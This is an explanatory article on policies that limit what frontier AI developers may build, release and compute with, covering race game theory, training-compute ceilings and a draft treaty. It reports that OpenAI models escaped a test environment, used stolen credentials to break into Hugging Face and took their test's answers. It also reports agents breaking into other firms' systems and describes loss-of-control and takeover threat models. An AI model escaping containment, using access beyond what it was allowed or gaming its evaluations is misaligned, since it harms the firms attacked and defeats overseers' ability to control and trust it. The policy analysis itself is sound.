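# Limiting what AI developers may build, release and compute with

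## What it means to limit developers' options

An option limit is a rule or barrier that makes a course of action unavailable to an artificial intelligence (AI) developer. For example, a government might ban training runs above a certain size, or a company might keep its own researchers from using a newly trained model for some months. A tax on large training runs is not an option limit, because a developer that pays the tax can still do the run.

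Most proposals concern frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train models at or near the highest current capability. Proponents worry about a race in which each developer or state spends less time or care because it fears a rival will get there first. They hope each developer will take more care once neither it nor its rivals can rush. Critics doubt that the dangers are real, or that limits would hold across borders.

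### How developers make and use a frontier model

Work on a frontier model starts with research. Staff test methods in small experiments, increasingly with AI agents writing the code, and apply what works to larger models. This research and every later stage require compute, the processing power of specialized chips in data centers. No developer has as much compute as it would like, so each has to divide its supply among different uses. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes between compute for serving outside customers, for safety research, and for making models more capable.

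In training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. The model then practices tasks such as programming and gets rewards for success. Developers and regulators count the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the first part of training is

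FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The practice stage comes on top of that.

Developers test a model during and after training, for example to see whether it can break into computer systems. Then they use it, often inside the company first. Running a trained model, for staff or for customers, is called inference. Developers can release a model to the public by offering access through a website, which they can later shut off, or by publishing its parameters, which nobody can take back.

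Internal use deserves attention because a developer's newest model can help build the next one. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If AI models take over the work of building better models, and those models then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

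A limit can apply at any of these stages. Chip controls apply before the research begins. A research compute cap limits how much compute developers may use to build more capable models, and a training ceiling bans runs above a stated number of FLOP. A waiting period keeps a finished model out of AI research for a set time, and a permit rule keeps it from customers until an authority approves it. The choice of stage matters because a permit at release doesn't limit what a model might do during testing or what it contributes to its successor.

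### Four ways to change what a developer does

Suppose a developer has the chips, data and money for a training run ten times as large as its last, and must decide whether to start it.

A government can take away a developer's option to do something, such as a training run above a certain size. If the law bans such runs and inspectors would notice one, or if nobody will sell the developer enough chips, the limit works even if the developer expects the run to be profitable and disagrees with the government about the danger.

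Governments can also change the payoffs. Left alone, the developer starts the run if it expects to earn more than the run costs. With a tax *T*, and liability for damages *D* that will arise with probability *p*, it starts only if

expected revenue > cost + *T* + *pD*

and a subsidy for waiting would push the same way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has this kind of influence in mind when he writes that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. The choice stays with the developer, though, and a company that expects to capture a whole market may be willing to pay a very large tax. Liability has a further weakness where the gravest harms are concerned, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets.

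Another approach is to supply information. The developer might have to report the planned run, test the model at intervals and let auditors in. Six large US technology companies signed a similar, voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The developer in the example could sign the accord and start its run immediately. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Information can still matter a lot if somebody is prepared to act on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, mainly because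 nobody could otherwise verify a promise to slow down.

Lastly, the people in charge can change their beliefs or values. They may conclude that the run is more dangerous than they thought, or that they have no right to impose the danger on others. Something like this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, after the company's AI agents broke into other firms' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and, as Axios reported, said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But persuasion has to reach every developer able to start such a run. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, notes that an actor who thinks the danger is imaginary may rush ahead whatever the others do, and may not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

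Actual policies mix these methods. A ban with a small fine works like a tax. If breaking a training ceiling costs $50 million and the run will earn billions, a company can still choose to break it. Bans also depend on information, since inspectors must be able to see the run. One proposal from the AI Futures Project looks like a reporting rule but works by changing companies' payoffs. Companies would have to devote part of their compute to safety research and publish the results. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors.

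### Who imposes a limit, and on what

Limits on developers' options restrict what they may build, release or compute with. A developer can set these limits for itself, or one state or several states together can impose them. The table gives an example of each combination. The examples in the last column are proposals or hypothetical cases, but some of the others have already happened. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, in the summer of 2026, the Trump administration made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

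| | The developer itself | One state | Several states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Building** | OpenAI pauses training after a security breach | A law bans training runs above a set number of FLOP | A treaty sets one training ceiling for all members |
| **Releasing** | A company keeps a finished model for internal use | US officials delay the rollout of GPT-5.6 | Members agree to release no model that fails a shared test |
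| **Computing** | A company reserves part of its chips for safety research | A government blocks exports of advanced chips | Members inspect one another's data centers and cap their size |

The rows overlap because limiting a developer's chips also limits what it can build. This is much of the appeal of restricting compute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats compute as the main point of intervention. Carlsmith also sees leverage in compute, since frontier models need large amounts of it from a very specific supply chain.

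Carlsmith distinguishes between individual and collective "capability restraint", by which he means holding back the development of more capable AI. Individual restraint is what one actor can do alone, and it takes two main forms. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead". If it is three months ahead, it can spend three months on safety before starting its large training run and still not fall behind. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. The reasons Carlsmith lists for dropping out include refusing to be the one who destroys humanity, even if somebody else will do it anyway, and wanting to ease the pressure on rivals a little. A developer that has dropped out can still publish safety research.

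A developer can restrain itself without anyone else's agreement. But if it is ahead, its lead gives it only as much extra time as its rivals need to catch up, which may not be long when everyone is racing. If it drops out, the danger from the remaining developers is still there. According to Fudan University's summary, a 2026 report on a pause mechanism similarly concluded that one laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its broader safety aims.

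Collective restraint means that several actors slow down because of their dealings with one another or because an outside authority makes them. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both national regulation and international agreements, but he is more hopeful about regulation because states exist partly to solve coordination problems that private actors will not. No body plays that role among states, and he is not sure that one should, given how much power it would hold. So a US training ceiling would be collective restraint for American companies but, if no other country followed, individual restraint for the United States.

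The AI Futures Project thinks that even a limit in the United States alone would slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (train their own models on the outputs) and less advanced methods to steal. The size of the slowdown depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

Campaigners asked for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme for developers to stop together when tests reveal dangerous abilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause in that situation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The call drew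 more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

In 2026 the companies' own staff began calling for limits on AI development. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, the first frontier developer to do so. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they were sitting. One of the two was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule requiring a permit for release would not have covered it.

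A week after that disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier models' capabilities, without necessarily stopping it. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would require.

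The signatories asked for the means to impose limits, but not for any particular limit or an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The modest request probably helped to attract signatures. The letter had 1,171 in one early version and 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it on August 2. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The signatories were still a small minority of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a rough count from the first day: about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned about superintelligence and found the wording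 far too soft for a technology that might destroy civilization.

The US government has so far given the signatories little of what they wanted. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although the White House took steps toward an incident hotline between the two countries. But in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to pace development together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement and announced some voluntary steps by Anthropic. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

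### The dangers, and those who doubt them

Most advocates of limits fear loss of control above all: AI systems would pursue aims their developers never intended, and people would be unable to correct them or shut them down. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also cites the risks of people using AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and of serious economic disruption. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* adds the risk of an extreme concentration of power, in which AI surveillance could entrench an authoritarian government.

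Nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are. AI Futures Project uses a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed as a working example, but stresses that the figure is highly uncertain. Soares describes experts as split between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilization at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%.

Trump and his allies regard the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump blamed "negative forces" for claims about things he said would not happen, as MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported. Some people who take the danger seriously also suspect self-interest. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that race and asks why its chief executive should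 help to set the pace. Signatures from staff at rival companies weaken the charge that the letter served Anthropic alone, but they do not settle who should decide.

Carlsmith accepts that if loss of control is a fantasy, burdensome limits meant to prevent it are a waste. He asks people who think it is a fantasy what evidence would change their minds, and what they would then think of limits. He hesitates about limits himself because international ones tend to concentrate power over AI in fewer hands, so a measure against one of the dangers on the list could make another worse.

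## How removing an option changes a race

A developer deciding whether to rush has to guess what its rivals will do. A limit that prevents its rivals from rushing changes that guess, so it can affect even developers that are still free to rush. Game theorists analyze such situations by assigning each outcome a number, called a payoff, for how much each player values it. They then look for stable outcomes, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

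### Waiting pays if the rival waits

Carlsmith describes a race between two countries to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Imagine that you run one of them. You put the risk of human extinction at 50% if you rush ahead alone, at 60% if your rival does, and at 10% if neither of you does. Carlsmith gives no numbers for how much you value each outcome, so suppose that extinction is worth 0 to you, a world order under your leadership 1, one under your rival's leadership 0.5, and a shared one 0.75. If both of you rush, a coin toss decides who finishes first. Your payoffs are then:

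- both wait: 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675
- you rush alone: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- your rival rushes alone: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- both rush: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35

Suppose your rival sees the race the same way. Each of you does better by waiting if the other waits (0.675 against 0.5) and by rushing if the other rushes (0.35 against 0.2). So there are two stable outcomes, both waiting or both rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who all prefer a stag, which they can catch only together, but who will each chase a hare if they doubt the others.

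Your choice depends on *q*, the probability you give to your rival waiting. Waiting is better if

0.675*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) > 0.5*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*)

which is true when *q* is above about 46%. If you think there is a 40% chance that your rival will wait, you will rush, even though you would much rather that both of you waited. Your rival may be making the same calculation about you. Carlsmith warns that prophecies can fulfill themselves in such a game, since a country that treats its opponent's defection as certain gives the opponent a reason to defect. This could matter for the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although many Americans talk as if the race were under way.

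Sometimes no limit is necessary. Suppose both countries build a superintelligence if both rush, and their safety efforts succeed or fail independently. Humanity then survives only if both efforts succeed, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, and your payoff from a double rush falls to 0.15. Waiting while your rival rushes would give you 0.2, so waiting is best whatever your rival does. Carlsmith mentions this possibility, though it helps only if both sides understand the danger.

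### Confidence makes rushing pay

Now suppose each country trusts its own engineers more. Each puts the risk of its own rush at only 20%, and still puts the other's at 60%. Rushing alone is now worth 0.8 to a country, and if both rush, the race is worth ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5 to each. The table also shows how the race looks to a player who sees no risk.

| Your belief about extinction | Both wait | You rush alone | Rival rushes alone | Both rush |
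|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your rush carries a 50% risk | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Your rush carries a 20% risk | 0.675 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nothing carries any risk | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With a 20% risk, you do better by rushing whether your rival waits (0.8 against 0.675) or rushes (0.5 against 0.2). Both of you therefore rush and get 0.5, although you would each have got 0.675 if you had both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer solves it, because you do better by rushing even if you are certain your rival will wait.

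You would switch to always rushing if you put the risk of your own rush below 32.5%. Even with Carlsmith's original risk figures, you would always rush if you valued a shared world order at less than about 0.56, barely more than one run by your rival.

Much of the debate about racing is over which of these games it resembles. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out and reject the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing increases several dangers and makes the opponent more likely to race, so it does not serve a country's own interests. In effect, they doubt the 0.8 in the example. There is some reason to share that doubt, since two countries cannot both be right if each considers itself three times as safe as the other.

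### What a ban achieves in each game

In the stag hunt, a ban on rushing that binds both countries removes the bad stable outcome and leaves each with a payoff of 0.675. Neither loses an option it would want to use, because each prefers to wait when the other must wait. The ban needs relatively little enforcement, since each country only has to be more than 46% sure that the other will comply, and inspections can provide that confidence.

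In the stag hunt, a ban can work even if it applies only to you. If your rival can see that you can't rush, it waits too, because waiting gives it 0.675 and rushing gives it 0.5.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a ban on both sides raises each side's payoff from 0.5 to 0.675, but either could gain another 0.125 by secretly breaking it while the other complied. The ban therefore has to make rushing impossible or carry a penalty large enough to outweigh that gain. If the ban applies only to you, your rival rushes, your payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and by your own estimate the risk of extinction rises from 40% to 60%. Opponents of unilateral limits have this case in mind, and they are right if the numbers are like these.

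A player who sees no risk gets 0.75 whether both players wait or both rush, so it gains nothing from a ban on rushing that applies to both. If waiting had any downside, such as a delay to new medicines, this player would oppose the ban. A careful rival in a stag hunt would wait if it expected the other player to wait, but it knows this player will rush, so it rushes too.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

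Real races can have more than two participants, and participants know different amounts about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race with both features. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

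A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has an extra risk *ε* of disaster. The team stops cutting corners when these effects balance:

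*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
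|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams and extra enmity make these races more dangerous, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability, and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

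More surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team's safety then depends on its lead over the second-place team, so a close race is dangerous.

The model provides a strong argument for a minimum safety level that binds everyone. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A rule that forced all of them to choose *s* = 1 would remove the risk of disaster without changing anyone's chance of winning. A team that adopted *s* = 1 alone would reduce its chance of winning. The argument assumes that complete safety is possible and that its only drawback is lost speed. Teams could not comply with a rule requiring complete safety if nobody knew how to make a system safe.

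Limits that shut some teams out, as chip controls may do, have a less certain effect. Going from five teams to two lowers the risk if nothing else changes. But if the excluded teams' governments retaliate and enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the risk stays at 67% when everyone knows every team's capabilities.

### Deploying at an expected loss

In Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, the size of the disaster has no effect at all on when the race ends. Two states are each deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Deployment costs *I* and yields a system worth *V*. The system is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both states lose *D*. The state that moves second gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

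leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Each state prefers to lead when *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

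Suppose that *I* is 10, *D* is 100, *π* is 0.8 and the winner takes everything. A state prefers leading to following once the system is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it breaks even only at 37.5. At a value of 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. Each state deploys to avoid being the follower, even though both would be better off if neither did.

A state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6, preventing the rival from going first is worth another 20 to it. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium". The premium grows with *D*, so people who fear a disaster most and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to race.

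Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would help, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He prefers making the leader liable for a disaster or sharing the prize. In the numerical example, the suicide region closes if the second state gets at least 40% of the value. Liability is less promising, because under Tan's payoffs the leader in a winner-takes-all race would wait until the system was worth 37.5 only if it owed the entire *D*. (His formula for the necessary liability gives zero in this case, which does not follow from his other equations.) No leader could pay *D*, which is one reason to consider a ban instead.

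A ban on both states could stay in place until research had raised *π*. At *π* = 0.95, a system would break even at a value of only about 15.8, so it would make sense to deploy one worth 25. A ban on one state could also slow the other. A leader that is certain its rival cannot deploy no longer fears coming second, so it can wait until deploying would be worthwhile even without a race. The leader has to stay certain, though, and Tan warns that a state that sees its rival close to success may deploy an unsafe system first in desperation.

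The disaster cancels out only because Tan assumes that if you don't deploy, your rival will immediately deploy a system that is just as likely to fail. In stag hunt terms, his players treat *q* as zero.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption and find that danger can slow a race. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, anywhere from zero to one, and see each other's progress. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms can go. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. If the disaster rate *λ* is constant once capability is ahead of safety, the equilibria the authors compare are as follows:

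- racing only, if *λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)
- racing or pacing, if *λ* lies between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*
- pacing only, if *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*

In the middle range, which resembles the stag hunt, a limit could help the firms reach the outcome they both prefer. In the low range, the firms would rather race than pace together, so they have no reason to ask for a limit. The public may still want one, because the firms in the model count only their lost profits and not the harm to everybody else. If safety is too far behind, a firm that is ahead keeps racing instead of starting to pace.

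Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide a new model for some time can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that ignorance is safest. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to one another, so they can use knowledge only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach by speeding up, which discourages breaches. Real developers can also react to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to a lasting limit.

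### When a blanket rule does harm

A series of models by The Anh Han and co-authors shows how a limit could make people worse off. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whatever has worked well for others and do not calculate the best choice in advance. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, have teams compete for a large prize *B* that takes a careful team *W* rounds to reach. A careless team moves *s* times as fast but loses its winnings with probability *p*. (Here *s* is speed, not safety.)

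When the prize is close and large, the other earnings hardly matter. Two careful teams share the prize and earn *B*/2*W* each per round. Two careless teams earn (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W* each. Caution is therefore better for the group if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless team that meets a careful one wins the whole prize. Taking both kinds of opponent into account, caution spreads only if

*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*), so *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

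If careless teams are one and a half times as fast as careful ones, caution spreads by itself when the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though the group would be better off with caution. Below 33%, the group gains from carelessness because the extra speed makes up for the occasional failure. With more teams, carelessness spreads over a wider range of risks, since one careless team is enough to beat all the careful ones.

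Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) then added punishment in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. When the risk is below 33%, having an authority or another team slow down every careless team can suppress useful risk-taking. Regulators cannot easily avoid this mistake, because they rarely know how risky a new technology is until people have used it widely.

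Voluntary commitments are one proposed alternative. Before the race, two teams can promise each other to be careful, and the promise counts only if both make it. Punishment slows down a team that breaks its promise but doesn't apply to one that never promised. Refusing to promise still brings little advantage, because the most successful strategy at intermediate risks is to keep promises, punish cheats, and race carelessly against anyone who refuses to promise. In simulations, most teams took risks when the risk was low, and most were careful when it was high. At intermediate risks, commitments worked better than punishment alone, though some cheats survived when punishing them was a heavy burden on the punisher.

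These models fit catastrophic risks poorly because, in them, a failure harms only the team that took the risk. A team that declines to promise can then reasonably be left alone, since it risks only its own winnings. That argument fails if the team's failure could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Caution would then be better for society at risks well below 33%, but the teams' own incentives would stay the same. The models are therefore a good argument against blanket limits on ordinary AI products, but a weak one against limits on systems that could cause a global disaster.

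*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzes the choices of 338 people who played such a game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers expected more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, with nearly double the odds in the two fullest regressions. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, though this was significant in only one of those regressions.

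The researchers ran these analyses after their original predictions had failed, so other experiments should test the results. If the results hold up, stopping one player's unsafe moves could also lead the other to make fewer of them.

### When removing an option helps

A ban helps only if waiting is safer than rushing. With Carlsmith's figures, a ban on both sides is better than both sides rushing as long as the risk under the ban is below about 53%. Time alone may not make waiting safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies whose safety research gradually makes powerful systems less dangerous. If the companies learned nothing from that research, slowing down would increase the danger, because they would spend more months with risky systems in use.

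A limit must also bind enough of the developers. Gan considers a race between three companies with a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project's working example. If one company almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule makes all three almost stop, the risk falls to 6%. One company's restraint therefore reduces the risk by about 27% as much as the common rule does. The exact numbers deserve little weight, since Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the companies would devote half their compute to research. The common rule is also extreme, stretching an 18-month race to 69 months. If it could delay the finish by at most a year, the risk would still be 47%.

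Limits are most useful when coming first is worth much more than coming second. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on AI and social behavior, notes that most existing models are based on a winner-takes-all race, and that AI development need not be one. In Gan's model, if finishing early mattered half as much to a company's chance of winning the prize, racing companies would put only 8% of their compute into research, and the risk would fall to 49% without any rule about speed. Limits are less useful where companies can do well in second place or agree to share the prize.

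Finally, developers must not be able to replace the lost option with another that is just as dangerous. In the two-country example rushing is a single choice, but a real developer can speed up in many ways. Gan tests a rule that makes each company use 25% of its compute for safety, up from 5%. The companies respond by taking compute from customers and raising the share they devote to research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls only from 75% to about 54%, whereas the same safety share under a common limit on research would cut it to about 4%.

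## Ceilings on training runs

Under a training ceiling, developers may still train smaller models, look for better methods and run the models they already have. How much a ceiling slows a race depends on how far these activities can make up for the limit on size.

### Counting a run before it starts

The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives one estimate of a run's size. The hardware gives another:

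FLOP ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that a run achieves. A reader commenting on *my picture of the present in ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If Anthropic used the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, each performing 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, three months at 40% utilization would come to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

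A developer has to choose the model's size and reserve the chips before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take. This lets a regulator refuse a run in advance. Outsiders know much less. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, has had to infer some models' training compute from their test scores because the developers published too little information.

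Developers would look for operations that don't count, so a ceiling needs precise rules. One problem is that chips can do more operations per second if each is less precise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would count either the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The Mythos estimate assumes 8-bit operations, so under this rule a developer could not halve the count by converting it to 16-bit ones. The draft also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (the practice stage of training) and any other process that adjusts a model's parameters.

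Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would count every computation that could have affected a model's output, going back to the last point at which a person significantly changed the input. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP training a small model on the outputs of a large one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Aguirre's total for the small model would be at least 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the total under the MIRI definition appears to be only 10²⁴. But Aguirre leaves out discarded trial models, so a developer could train a hundred candidates and count only the best.

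### Why limit compute and not capability

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards may be too late. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Inspectors can, however, measure compute, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

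Training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do, though. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that predict a model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its training compute. These laws assume fixed methods and data, and they don't predict the loss at which a model could design a weapon or automate AI research. Narrow models can also do a lot with very little compute. Aguirre's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, which used about a hundred-thousandth as many FLOP as GPT-4.

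One reader of MIRI's explanation thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 can perform that much computation in little more than a day, so no government could enforce a ceiling low enough to prevent it. MIRI admits that its own ceiling is a gamble that superintelligence will need more than 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods available when the treaty begins. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff an unknown distance away, when the sensible thing is to brake hard.

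### Thresholds that don't forbid anything

Existing laws use FLOP thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer may still finish the run and start a larger one. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report runs above the same threshold.

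None of these thresholds is an option limit. They also don't need to be as accurate as a ceiling. If the EU sets its number too low, developers of some harmless models have to do unnecessary paperwork, and the Commission can change the number without a full vote of the European Parliament. A ceiling set too low deprives people of useful models, and one set too high may let a developer train a dangerous model that nobody can contain.

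### The MIRI treaty

Scher and colleagues propose to ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a run costs about a million dollars, and some 2025 models were already trained with more compute. They chose a low limit because they expected methods to improve before any treaty took effect. They point to precedents in arms control, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of warships.

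The draft has two lower thresholds. For models that existed before the treaty, any further training above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the main ceiling, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they could stop them from making large improvements. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, new runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would see the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list. Exceptions could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

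The limits on chips follow from these numbers. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At 40% utilization, the larger run would take five years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone trying to cheat with a single small cluster would need a long time.

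The United States and China would both have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, another would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two would form the initial executive council, each with a veto. They would press other countries to join by offering security and access to chips or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist.

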